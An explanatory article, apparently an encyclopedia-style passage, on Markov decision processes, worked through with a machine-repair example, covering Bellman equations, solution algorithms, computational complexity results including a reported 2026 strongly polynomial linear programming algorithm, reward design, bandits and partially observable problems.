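# Markov decision problems: approximate planning when optimal policies are intractable, and the choice of reward function

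## Markov decision processes, policies and value

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions with uncertain outcomes. At each step, a decision maker (a person or program) observes the state of a system and picks an action. The action brings a numerical reward, and the system moves to a new state that depends partly on the action and partly on chance. Researchers use MDPs to model problems such as stock control, queues, machine maintenance, robot arms and board games. Solving an MDP means finding a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward.

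Using a Markov decision process raises two difficulties. First, the best policy often takes far too long to compute, even for someone who knows every detail of the system. Sutton and Barto (2018) point out in *Reinforcement Learning* that people know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and may still be unable to solve it. Planners, which take a model and a reward and return a policy or a next action, therefore often return something less than the best. Second, somebody has to write down the rewards, and bad rewards lead to policies nobody wanted. When a planner can't find the best policy, the rewards must also distinguish decent policies from poor ones.

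MDPs date from the 1950s. Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced a closely related model, which Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe as the first general dynamic model of a game. An MDP is a stochastic game with only one player, as Neyman explains in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*. Bellman studied the one-player case in *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957) because of a practical problem about replacing industrial equipment. Ronald Howard's book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* followed in 1960. Its examples were artificial, and Howard could not explain why until later.

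Howard (2002) recalled in *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes* that the real problem came from confidential work for the retailer Sears, Roebuck on mailing catalogues. The model had about 50 states and a time step of one season, and its reward was the marginal profit less the cost of the catalogues. A mailing also affected the next state, so the policy with the highest expected profit in the coming season was not the best one. The model predicted that the new policy would raise the profitability of the catalogue business by a few percent, or several million dollars a year. When Sears applied the policy to all its customers, the results closely matched this prediction.

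### The parts of the model

A much smaller problem can show how all of this works. A workshop owns a machine that is either good (G) or worn (B). The workshop can run the machine in either condition and can repair it when it is worn.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | run | 10 | G with probability 0.8, B with probability 0.2 |
| B | run | 4 | B |
| B | repair | −5 | G |

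The table lists the states, the actions available in each state, the transition probabilities and the rewards. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the expected reward for that action. The table does not give the horizon, which is the period over which decisions are made, or a criterion for comparing streams of rewards, and both are still needed. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, reserve the term "Markov decision problem" for a process that comes with such a criterion, though they admit that hardly anyone keeps to the distinction.

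Rewards are single numbers, with costs counted as negative rewards, so the modeller has to put different kinds of reward on one scale. In an example from Puterman and Chan, a player in a fantasy game wins a sword, a shield and a vial of magic potion. To model this as an MDP, the modeller has to assign a number to each item, and the player then has to be indifferent between any two sets of items with the same total.

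### What the state has to contain

A decision process is Markov if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that matters for the future, rather than as a claim that the world has no memory. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on what the modeller chose to record in the state.

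Suppose the workshop's owner keeps a log that records both G and B as a single state, "in working order". The chance that the next run pays 10 is 1 straight after a repair, 0.8 after a run that paid 10, and 0 after a run that paid 4. These chances differ even though the recorded state and the action are the same in all three cases, so the process on this log is not Markov. No rule based only on the recorded state can have the owner repair the machine when it is worn and leave it alone when it is good.

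The same problem arises in mechanics, where a moving object's position doesn't determine where it will be a moment later, because it could be travelling in any direction. Position and momentum together determine its future position if it is a rigid body of known inertia under known torques. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* use this as their standard example of a proper state.

Adding the missing history to the state restores the Markov property, but it can greatly increase the number of states. Bellman's 1957 paper describes a machine with k possible sources of failure, where the chance that each source causes trouble depends on how long it has gone unchecked. Bellman defines the state as the list (n₁, n₂, …, nₖ), where nᵢ is the number of items produced since someone last examined source i. With six sources and counts from 0 to 99, the machine has a trillion states.

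### Policies and horizons

A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The workshop has a choice only in state B, so it has just two deterministic policies: always repair a worn machine, or never repair it. More elaborate policies could depend on the whole history, but the standard criteria rarely require them. Puterman and Chan note that the space needed to store such a policy grows exponentially with the length of the horizon.

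In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) favored simple policies over comparing every possible sequence of decisions from start to finish, because that comparison demands too much information. Someone who always knows what to do in the current state never needs to know the later decisions in advance.

The return is the sum of the rewards along one course of events, and the horizon is the number of steps in that sum. When the horizon is finite, the best action can depend on the time left as well as on the state. Suppose the machine is worn and the workshop will close soon, leaving the machine with no resale value. With one step left, running it earns a reward of 4 and repairing it earns −5. With two left, running twice earns 8, while repairing and then running earns 5. With three left, running throughout earns 12, but repairing first has an expected total of −5 + 10 + (0.8 ×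 10 + 0.2 × 4) = 13.8. The best policy is therefore to repair a worn machine when at least three steps remain and otherwise to run it.

When there is no natural end, the plain sum may be infinite, and every policy that goes on earning would then look equally good. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

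If no reward exceeds M in size and γ is below 1, the return cannot exceed M/(1 − γ). When rewards are money, γ can reflect the fact that money now is worth more than money later. Puterman and Chan give another interpretation, in which the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, whatever the decision maker does. The expected undiscounted total up to that random stop then equals the expected discounted return. Their example is a foraging animal that a predator may kill at any time. Shapley's games also end with some non-zero probability at every step, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry explains, and this keeps the expected payoffs finite.

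The third common criterion is the long-run average reward per step. It suits systems that run indefinitely with very frequent decisions, such as a queue that a manager checks every second, where there is little reason to value the next minute less than this one. A good machine lasts five runs on average before it wears out, and a repair then takes one step. Repairing it each time therefore earns an average of 50 − 5 = 45 over six steps, or 7.5 per step. Without repairs, the machine eventually stays worn and earns 4 per step.

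### Value and the Bellman equation

Because of chance, the same policy can lead to a high return on one occasion and a low one on another, so there is no single return to maximise. In 1954, Bellman dealt with this by judging a policy by its average return. The value of a state s under a policy π, written V^π(s), is the expected return from starting in s and following π from then on. The value function assigns each state its value.

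Values can look hard to compute, since they average over endless streams of rewards. What makes them manageable is that the return from now on equals the reward for this step plus γ times the return from the next step on. Taking the expectation of both sides gives an equation for each state:

V^π(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′)

This is the Bellman equation for π, where π(s) is the policy's action in state s and the sum runs over every possible next state s′. If the policy is randomised, we also average over its actions. With two states, it is a system of two linear equations in two unknowns.

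To get from the value of a given policy to the best possible value, Bellman used what he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. So suppose the decision maker takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The expected return is then r(s, a) plus γ times the expected best value of the next state. The best value of s is the largest such number on offer:

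V(s) = max { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

with the maximum taken over the actions available in s. This is the Bellman optimality equation. The unknown V appears on both sides, which raises the question of whether a solution exists and whether there could be several.

For finitely many states and actions and a γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, and Neyman's proof is short. Suppose two guesses at the values differ by at most 10 in any state. If each guess is put into the right-hand side, the rewards are the same and future values are multiplied by γ, so with γ = 0.9 the results differ by at most 9. Repeating this step brings the guesses closer together, and they converge to a solution. There cannot be two solutions, because the step would shrink the gap between them, yet it leaves each solution unchanged.

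Neyman then shows, crediting the statistician David Blackwell, that a decision maker who picks a maximising action in each state earns these values. No other policy yields more from any starting state, even if it uses the whole history or chooses actions at random, so a discounted problem can be solved with a rule that chooses actions from the current state alone. Several algorithms find the solution when the states can all be listed.

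### The machine, solved

Take γ = 0.9 and the policy of repairing a worn machine. Its Bellman equations are

V(G) = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 V(G) + 0.2 V(B))

V(B) = −5 + 0.9 V(G)

Substituting the second line into the first gives V(G) = 9.1 + 0.882 V(G), so V(G) is about 77.1 and V(B) is about 64.4. If the owner never repairs the machine, it earns 4 at every step once it is worn, so V(B) = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 and V(G) is about 61.4.

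Repairing is better from both states. It is also optimal, because it satisfies the optimality equation in B, the only state with a choice. Running the worn machine once and then returning to the repair policy has an expected return of 4 + 0.9 × 64.4, or about 62.0, which is less than 64.4. The policy of never repairing does not satisfy the equation, because repairing once in B and never again has an expected return of −5 + 0.9 × 61.4, or about 50.3, which is more than the 40 from never repairing.

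Whether a repair is worthwhile depends on γ. A repair costs 9 today, 5 for the work and 4 in lost output, and provides a good machine instead of a worn one at the next step. Let D be the difference in value between a good machine and a worn one if the owner makes no further repairs. A good machine earns 6 more immediately and is still good one step later with probability 0.8, so D = 6 + 0.8γD, which gives D = 6/(1 − 0.8γ). The repair is worthwhile when γD > 9, which requires γ > 15/22, or about 0.68. At γ = 0.5, never repairing is better, with values of 18 in G and 8 in B, compared with 17.3 and 3.6 for repairing.

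The machine and the rewards are the same in both cases, but changing γ has changed the best action. The discount factor is therefore part of the objective, and anyone who lowers it to make a calculation easier may be solving a different problem. If γ is read as the probability that the workshop continues after each step, its expected lifetime is ten steps when γ is 0.9 and about three when γ is 0.68.

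Neyman proves, again following Blackwell, that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1, and that this policy also has the best long-run average reward. For this machine, that policy is to repair, and it is optimal once the discount factor reaches 15/22.

### Reward, return, value and the designer's goal

Reward, return and value are different quantities, though people often call all three "reward". Strictly, a reward is received at one step, like the 10 for running a good machine. A return is the discounted total of the rewards over one course of events. Under the repair policy with γ = 0.9, a machine that starts good and never wears out has a return of 100, while one that wears out after every run has a return of about 28.9. The value, 77.1, is the average return over all possible courses of events, weighted by their probability, and the owner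 may never see exactly that return. An owner who maximises value is also risk-neutral, like the gambler in Puterman and Chan's example who is indifferent between a certain $100 and an even chance of $200 or nothing.

The model does not include the designer's goal. Perhaps the workshop's owner wants a steady living, or customers who get their orders on time. The rewards 10, 4 and −5 are an attempt to express that goal in a form a planner can use, and they can be wrong even if every calculation that uses them is correct. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. In their framework, the reward always comes from outside the decision maker because it defines the task. Even a simple goal can be translated into the wrong rewards, and whether every goal can be expressed as a reward is a separate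 question.

An exercise in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* describes a robot learning to escape a maze. Its designer gives it a reward of +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and finds that it isn't getting any better at escaping. Every escape has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so the robot gains nothing by escaping sooner. Faster escapes would earn higher returns if the designer instead gave a reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze, or kept the +1 and set the discount factor γ below 1.

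Adding a constant to the rewards can change which policy is best. In the workshop, with γ = 0.9, adding 2 to every reward raises every value by 20 and leaves the best policy unchanged. But if 2 is added to each −1 in the maze, the robot earns +1 for every step it stays inside, so its best policy is never to leave.

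## Solving a problem whose states can all be listed

The workshop's problem had only two states, so we could solve it by hand. The Bellman optimality equation still has exactly one solution when there are a thousand states, but to find it we must work out which action attains the maximum in each state. We can't feasibly do this by trying every policy, because even 100 states with two actions each give 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰. Value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming all avoid this search, provided we can write out the whole model as a table.

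### Value iteration

Neyman's proof that the optimality equation has only one solution doubles as an algorithm. Start with any guess at the values, such as 0 everywhere. Put the guess into the right-hand side of the equation for every state, and use the results as the next guess. Each pass through the states is a sweep. For the machine with γ = 0.9, the first three sweeps go like this:

| Sweep | V(G) | Run when worn | Repair when worn | V(B) |
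|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | −5 | 4 |
| 2 | 17.92 | 7.6 | 4 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 24.27 | 10.84 | 11.13 | 11.13 |

In the second sweep, for example, repairing is worth −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4, because the previous guess at V(G) was 10. From the third sweep on, repairing is worth more than running. After k sweeps starting from zero, each state's value is the best expected return with k steps left. One sweep per step therefore solves a finite-horizon problem exactly.

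With an infinite horizon, the values only get closer to the true ones, which here are about 77.1 and 64.4. The third sweep already gives the right action, although its estimate of V(G) is still more than 50 too low. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so cutting the error by a factor of a thousand takes at most 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 688 at 0.99 and 6,905 at 0.999. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 would greatly reduce the number of sweeps, but as the workshop showed, it can also change which policy is best.

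A single sweep takes at most kN² multiplications for N states with k actions each, because the computer sums over the possible next states for each action in each state. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is at most 10 million multiplications, which a laptop can do easily.

### Policy iteration

Howard's 1960 book introduced policy iteration, which improves a policy directly. The method starts with any policy and computes its values exactly by solving its Bellman equations, which are linear. Then, in every state, it switches to the action that would be best if the states that follow had those values. It repeats both steps until no state's action changes. The final policy's values satisfy the optimality equation, so the policy is optimal.

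Suppose the workshop starts with the policy of never repairing. Repairing once in B and then returning to that policy is worth 50.3, compared with 40 for never repairing, so the algorithm switches to repairing in B. Under the new policy's values, running the worn machine is no improvement, so the algorithm stops. It reaches the exact answer after one switch, and the same switch is enough at γ = 0.99.

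Each round raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, so the algorithm never returns to an earlier policy and must eventually stop. This guarantees only that the number of rounds is at most the number of policies, but a handful is usually enough in practice. A round takes more computation than a sweep of value iteration, since solving N linear equations by ordinary elimination takes on the order of N³ operations.

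Howard's version can switch the actions in every state at once. Another version, Dantzig's rule, makes only the switch with the largest immediate improvement in the whole table, then recomputes the values. The two versions do the same thing in the workshop example because it has only one choice to make, but they can behave very differently on large problems.

### The linear program

A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression, subject to linear inequalities. The optimality equation isn't linear because of its maximum. But a number equal to the maximum of several others is also the smallest number that is at least as large as each of them, so one inequality per action can replace the maximum. For the machine, the program is to minimise V(G) + V(B) subject to

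V(G) ≥ 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 V(G) + 0.2 V(B))

V(B) ≥ 4 + 0.9 V(B)

V(B) ≥ −5 + 0.9 V(G)

Any numbers that meet these conditions are at least as large as the true values, because substituting them into the right-hand side of the optimality equation never raises any of them, and repeating the substitution converges to the true values. The true values also meet the conditions, so they give the smallest sum. At the solution, the first and third conditions hold with equality and the second has slack, which shows that running a worn machine is suboptimal.

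In general, the program has one unknown per state and one inequality for each action in each state. Its dual, a companion program, has as unknowns the discounted number of times the process uses each action in each state. The simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programs, moves from corner to corner of the region that the inequalities allow. In the dual, each corner is a deterministic policy, and a move along an edge changes the action in one state. Dantzig's rule came from the simplex method, and here it amounts to a form of policy iteration that changes one state's action at a time.

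### Polynomial time, and the limits of parallel computers

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n² or n³, in the length n of the input. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) considers three versions of the problem, with finite horizons, discounted infinite horizons and long-run averages, all of which were already known to be in P. Linear programming, for instance, solves the discounted version in polynomial time even when γ is part of the input. Value iteration doesn't guarantee this, because adding a 9 to γ, as in going from 0.99 to 0.999, makes the input one digit longer but multiplies the number of sweeps by about ten.

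Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis then proved that all three problems are P-complete, which means that every problem in P can be translated into each of them by a conversion that many processors could carry out quickly in parallel. If planning had a very fast parallel algorithm, so would everything else in P, and most researchers doubt that. A thousand processors can still divide up the states within a sweep, but adding processors probably can't shrink the whole calculation to a few short rounds, because too many steps have to wait for earlier ones.

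The same paper shows that the deterministic versions of all three problems can be solved very fast in parallel. Repeated doubling helps explain why. Suppose a table holds the best one-step reward between each pair of states. Trying every possible midpoint for each pair and keeping the best gives the best two-step routes. Joining those in the same way gives the best four-step routes, and ten rounds cover 1,024 steps. Processors can work on all the pairs at once. When an action has several possible outcomes, routes no longer have a single midpoint where they can be joined. The best action depends on the values of all the states it might lead to, so the second half of the plan has to be computed before the first.

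### Counting operations instead of digits

A polynomial-time algorithm's running time can still depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. Suppose a decision maker with γ = 0.9 can take a single payment of 8.999 now or receive 1 at every step from the next one on. The stream is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so waiting is better. Value iteration from zero first ranks waiting higher in its 88th sweep. If the single payment is 8.999999 instead, with the same states and actions, it takes until the 153rd.

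A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this dependence. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) defines such an algorithm by two conditions. First, the number of additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons must be at most polynomial in how many numbers the input contains, however long those numbers are. Second, the length of the numbers computed along the way must be at most polynomial in the length of the input. The second condition is needed because a few operations can produce very long numbers. Squaring the number 2 fifty times takes only fifty multiplications, but the result has about 10¹⁵ binary digits.

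Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that Howard's policy iteration and Dantzig's rule are both strongly polynomial for MDPs with a fixed discount factor γ, but the bound on the number of operations grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Fearnley (2010) had already found average-reward problems on which Howard's policy iteration takes exponentially many rounds, and Hollanders and colleagues (2012) extended this result to discounted problems. These examples all used actions with random outcomes, which left open whether policy iteration could also take exponentially many rounds when every action has a certain outcome.

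Policy iteration, Howard's algorithm, does not always solve deterministic problems in polynomial time, even when each state has at most two actions. Zhong and Ye (2026) show this in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* by building problems that make the algorithm count in binary. Groups of states act as the bits of a counter, and the actions chosen there represent a number. The rewards are arranged so that each improvement of the policy adds 1 to that number. A 50-bit counter needs 5,909 states and makes policy iteration go through about 2⁵⁰ policies, or a thousand trillion.

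This doesn't contradict Ye's earlier theorem, because the discount factor in the construction depends on the number of states. With 5,909 states, γ begins with more than 3,500 nines after the decimal point, which is far closer to 1 than anyone would use to plan a warehouse. Extreme rewards aren't needed, however. Zhong and Ye also have a family whose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 88, and the number of rounds still grows faster than any polynomial, though more slowly than in the first construction.

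Dantzig's rule handles the same problems well. Post and Ye proved in 2015 that it is strongly polynomial on deterministic discounted MDPs whatever the discount factor, and Zhong and Ye prove the same for a version that maximises the long-run average. Surprisingly, making one switch at a time beats making them all at once. This is because Howard's version picks each state's action using the old policy's values, even though the actions in other states are changing at the same time. Zhong and Ye call the harm from this lack of coordination a price of "algorithmic anarchy".

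### The algorithm of November 2026

The obvious way to get a strongly polynomial algorithm for MDPs with chance and an arbitrary discount factor was to find one for linear programs in general. Whether one exists was a famous open question, included in the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of problems for the 21st century, and Dadush and colleagues still described it as open on October 20, 2026. Their methods covered several classes of linear programs, including those of MDPs with a fixed discount factor. Path-following interior point methods, a popular approach that tracks a curve through the inside of the allowed region, were known to fail in general because they need exponentially many steps on some programs.

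OpenAI settled the question on November 24, 2026, with a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists it alongside a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, which are related to Shapley's games. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the linear programming algorithm uses no randomness and that the proof assistant Lean has checked the key results.

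In the linear program for a discounted MDP, γ appears only as a factor in the coefficients, and the length of the coefficients no longer affects the bound on the number of operations. A single polynomial in the numbers of states and actions therefore now bounds the number of operations for every discount factor below 1, however close to 1 it is. The same reasoning applies to the long-run average criterion, which also has a linear program.

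This probably changes very little for someone with an MDP to solve. Faisal presents the algorithm as a faster way to solve linear programs, but a strongly polynomial bound doesn't imply that. It means that the bound on the number of arithmetic operations doesn't grow with the length of the input numbers, and most software stores every number at the same fixed length. Value iteration and policy iteration were already quick at γ = 0.99 with a few thousand states. An algorithm with a better worst case can easily be slower on ordinary problems.

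The simplex method shows how little worst cases can matter. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) describes a 2001 proof by Spielman and Teng that the method runs in polynomial time if the data contain a tiny amount of randomness, as real measurements do because they are never exact. A result OpenAI published on November 24 shows that some regions have corners so far apart that no route along the edges between them has polynomial length. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, concludes that a simplex method restricted to exact corners can't run in polynomial time, but adds that practical versions don't have this restriction. For MDPs, the difficulty is knowing which moves to make, not the distance, since changing one state's action at a time leads from any policy to the best one in at most N moves, one per state.

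All these guarantees are polynomial in the number of states, but a problem with a short description can have an enormous number of states. Bellman's machine with six sources of failure has a trillion. Storing one eight-byte value for each state would take 8 terabytes, and a full table of transition probabilities for a single action would have 10²⁴ entries. A seventh source of failure would multiply the number of states by 100.

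## What makes exact planning intractable

Fifty yes/no variables give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible states. A table with one eight-byte value per state would take up about 9 petabytes, roughly a thousand times the size of the table for Bellman's machine with six sources of failure. Even a problem with few states can be intractable if the decision maker can't see which state the system is in, or if several decision makers must act on different information.

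To compare such problems, researchers ask whether any policy has a value of at least K. Finding the best policy and its value would answer this yes/no question, so planning is at least as hard as answering it. Complexity classes group such questions by the resources a computer needs to answer them.

| Class | Resources needed | Proved to go beyond P? |
|---|---|---|
| P | polynomial time | |
| NP | polynomial time, with lucky guesses | no |
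| PSPACE | polynomial memory, for as long as it takes | no |
| EXP, or EXPTIME | exponential time | yes |
| NEXP | exponential time, with lucky guesses | yes |

Each class contains the ones above it, and the complete problems of a class are its hardest. It is proven that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an EXP-complete or NEXP-complete problem. For NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems, the same conclusion depends on the belief that these classes are larger than P, which nearly all experts hold but nobody has proved. In *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) call the first group provably intractable and the second probably intractable.

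Both labels describe the worst case, so an algorithm that fails on a few contrived problems may still solve every problem that arises in a particular warehouse.

### Many state variables

The time and memory needed to solve an MDP usually grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe its states and actions. Bellman called this the "curse of dimensionality". In *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, Rust (1996) traces the phrase to the preface of Bellman's 1957 book.

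A factored description of a problem gives the effect of each action on each variable, instead of listing the states. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) uses the example of building a sand castle, where the two variables are whether a moat exists and whether the castle exists. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. Building produces a castle with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't, and a failed attempt destroys an existing moat half the time. Adding a third variable, whether the castle has a flag, would add a few lines to the description but double the number of states.

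The sand castle problem is easy to solve with four states. Building straight away takes four attempts on average, while always digging a moat first takes five actions, so it is better to skip the moat. With fifty variables, a computer could still simulate the problem easily by drawing the new value of one variable at a time, but finding the best policy would be much harder.

Littman and colleagues report that planning from a factored description is EXP-complete. Exponential time is enough because a computer can write out the full table of states and solve the resulting problem by linear programming.

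Rintanen's *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* uses a game to show that some of these problems need more than polynomial time. Two players take turns changing the truth value of one of their own variables in a logical formula, and whoever first makes the formula true wins. The planner plays one side, and the other side moves at random. The planner earns 1 at every step, but if the opponent wins, it earns 0 from then on. A random opponent will eventually make the replies that a skilled one would choose, so the planner can average 1 only with a winning strategy. A polynomial-time planning algorithm could therefore be used to decide in polynomial time whether such a strategy exists, a problem already known to be EXP-complete.

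The problem is somewhat easier if the plan must finish within a polynomial number of steps. It is then PSPACE-complete, so it is only probably intractable. But Littman and colleagues point out that the best plan may still be too long to write down, because it can require a different action in each of exponentially many states, so they also studied short plans. Even for a fixed list of actions, it is hard to tell whether the chance of success exceeds a given threshold, because that chance is a sum over exponentially many possible sequences of events.

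Practical problems can be as hard as games with formulas. In *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994) consider a fixed set of customers who move between servers, as jobs do in a factory. The controller decides whom each server takes next and sometimes where a customer goes afterwards, and tries to maximise a weighted rate of completed services. This problem is EXP-complete, so it is intractable whether or not P equals NP. In their proof, the customers act as a computer's memory, each representing a 0 or a 1 depending on which of a pair of servers it is at. They set the rewards so that the best schedule carries out a computation.

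No real factory looks like that network, and a real one may be much easier to run. Some large problems can be split into small ones. If fifty machines each have their own repairer and their own rewards, and no machine affects another, a planner can solve fifty problems with two states each instead of one problem with 2⁵⁰ joint states.

### Bandits with an exact solution, and bandits without one

The multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, can be split into smaller problems almost as neatly. A decision maker has several projects and works on one of them at each step. That project yields a reward and may change state, while the others do not change. Twenty projects with ten states each have 10²⁰ joint states, and the projects affect each other because time spent on one delays the rest.

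John Gittins found an exact solution for the discounted version. He assigned each state of each project a number, now called the Gittins index, that depends only on that project. The best policy is always to work on the project with the highest current index. Twenty projects with ten states each need only 200 indices, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis note that polynomial-time algorithms can compute them.

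The index is the best rate of reward that the project offers up to some stopping point:

index = max { expected discounted reward before stopping / expected discounted number of steps before stopping }

with the maximum taken over all rules for when to stop. Suppose γ = 0.9 and project A pays 2 on its first step, 10 on its second and nothing after that. Stopping after one step gives a rate of 2, and stopping after two gives (2 + 9)/(1 + 0.9), or about 5.8. Going on any longer lowers the rate, so the index is 5.8. If project B pays 5 at every step, its index is 5, so the decision maker should do two steps of A and then switch to B for good. This is worth 11 + 0.81 × 50 = 51.5, compared with 50 for B alone. If B paid 6 instead, it would be better never to start on A.

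The method works only if idle projects don't change. Postponing a project then only delays its rewards, so the choice between two projects doesn't depend on the states of the others. In a restless bandit, idle projects change too. For example, while someone repairs one of twenty machines, the other nineteen keep wearing out. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that restless bandits are PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE) even when nothing happens by chance. *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control*, the 1999 version of their paper, classifies them as PSPACE-complete. An efficient exact method for restless bandits is therefore very unlikely, though nobody has ruled one out.

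### States on a continuous scale

Temperatures and bank balances can take any number in a range, so no table can list all the states. A planner can therefore only approximate the states' true values to within some error ε. The simplest way is to lay a grid over the states and solve the problem there, but a grid with 100 points per variable has 100ⁿ points for n variables.

Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, proved that no cleverer choice of points avoids this growth in general. In their model, n numbers between 0 and 1 describe the state and m such numbers describe the action. The rewards and the transition probabilities change only gradually from point to point, and an algorithm learns about them by looking them up at points of its choice. When ε is small and γ is close to 1, the number of lookups needed in the worst case grows in proportion to

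(1 / ((1 − γ)² ε))^(2n + m)

The exponent contains 2n, where n is the number of state variables, because a transition probability depends on both the present state and the next one. With one action variable, halving the error takes 2⁷ = 128 times as many lookups if there are three state variables, and 2²¹, or about two million, times as many if there are ten.

The proof uses an imaginary opponent who changes the problem wherever the algorithm hasn't looked. An algorithm that makes too few lookups leaves many small regions unexamined, and the opponent can shift a little probability between those regions, towards states with lower costs. Every lookup still gives the same result, so the algorithm returns the same values for both problems. But the true values differ by more than 2ε, so at least one result must be wrong by more than ε. The proof counts only lookups and allows unlimited computation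 between them, so it doesn't depend on any conjecture about complexity classes.

The theorem is about computing the values, but a planner may need only a good policy. Chow and Tsitsiklis originally wrote that a similar bound for policies followed easily. In *Errata* (2007), they conceded that their short argument didn't establish this, although they still thought the claim was probably true.

Rust's random algorithm avoids the bound for problems with continuous states but finitely many actions. It draws a random sample of states, solves the Bellman equation on the sample, and uses the sampled values to estimate the value of any other state. The sampling error depends mainly on the size of the sample, and much less on the number of variables, just as a poll of a thousand people is about as accurate for a large country as for a city. Rust's bound on the computing time grows with the fourth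 power of the number of variables and the fourth power of 1/ε, but the answer is accurate only on average over the random samples. The method doesn't extend to continuous actions in general, because choosing the best action at a single step can then be an optimisation problem that suffers from the curse of dimensionality, even with random algorithms.

Bray (2022), however, showed in *A Comment on "Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality"* that randomization breaks the curse only if nearly all the state variables behave like fresh random noise at each step. Of d variables, only around log d can depend in any important way on earlier states and actions. A machine's wear and a shop's stock don't behave like noise, because today's level largely determines tomorrow's. If the next state almost certainly lies in a tiny region, a random sample of states will probably miss that region.

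### Hidden states and beliefs

The methods so far assume that the decision maker always knows the current state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops this assumption. It has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards like any MDP, but after each action the decision maker receives only an observation, whose probability depends on the action and the hidden state. A policy must then choose actions based on everything observed so far.

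Suppose the workshop's owner can no longer see whether the machine is good or worn, and the accounts arrive too late to reveal its condition. After each step, the owner tests one item. A good machine spoils 10% of its items and a worn one spoils 50%. A repair costs 5 whether or not the machine needed it, and ensures that the machine is good at the next step.

The owner's belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given everything observed so far. Just after a repair, the machine is certainly good. After one run, it is still good with probability 0.8. If the test item is then faulty, Bayes' rule weighs both explanations:

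- good machine, faulty item: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- worn machine, faulty item: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

The new probability that the machine is good is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.10), or about 0.44. A sound item would have raised it to 0.88. If the owner runs the machine again and the next item is faulty too, the same calculation gives about 0.10.

The belief contains everything in the history that matters for the future, so a POMDP is also an MDP whose states are beliefs. This MDP has infinitely many states. Even from a known starting point, two possible observations per step can lead to 2³⁰ (about a billion) different beliefs after thirty steps.

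Beliefs do have a useful structure, in that the expected return of a fixed plan is linear in the belief. Suppose three steps remain and there is no discounting. Running the machine throughout has an expected return of 26.64 if it is good now and 12 if it is worn, so the plan's value is 12 + 14.64b, where b is the probability that the machine is good. Repairing first and then running twice is worth 13.8 in either case. The two values are equal when b is about 0.12. The owner should therefore keep running the machine after one faulty item, when b is 0.44, and repair it after two, when b is 0.10.

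Every plan with a fixed number of steps gives a straight line in the same way, and the best value at each belief is the height of the highest line. But the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of steps, because a plan has to specify an action for every sequence of observations. With two actions and two possible test results, there are 2 one-step plans, 8 two-step plans, 128 three-step plans and over 2 billion five-step plans. In the example, only 2 of the 128 three-step plans are ever best, because a repair is never worthwhile when fewer than three steps remain. In larger problems, a planner may have to keep many more plans.

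### How hard it is to plan with hidden states

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, even when the input is a table of all the states. Ordinary MDPs are easy to solve in that form. Polynomial memory is enough for a POMDP because a computer can search the tree of possible histories one branch at a time, reusing the same memory, although this may take exponential time.

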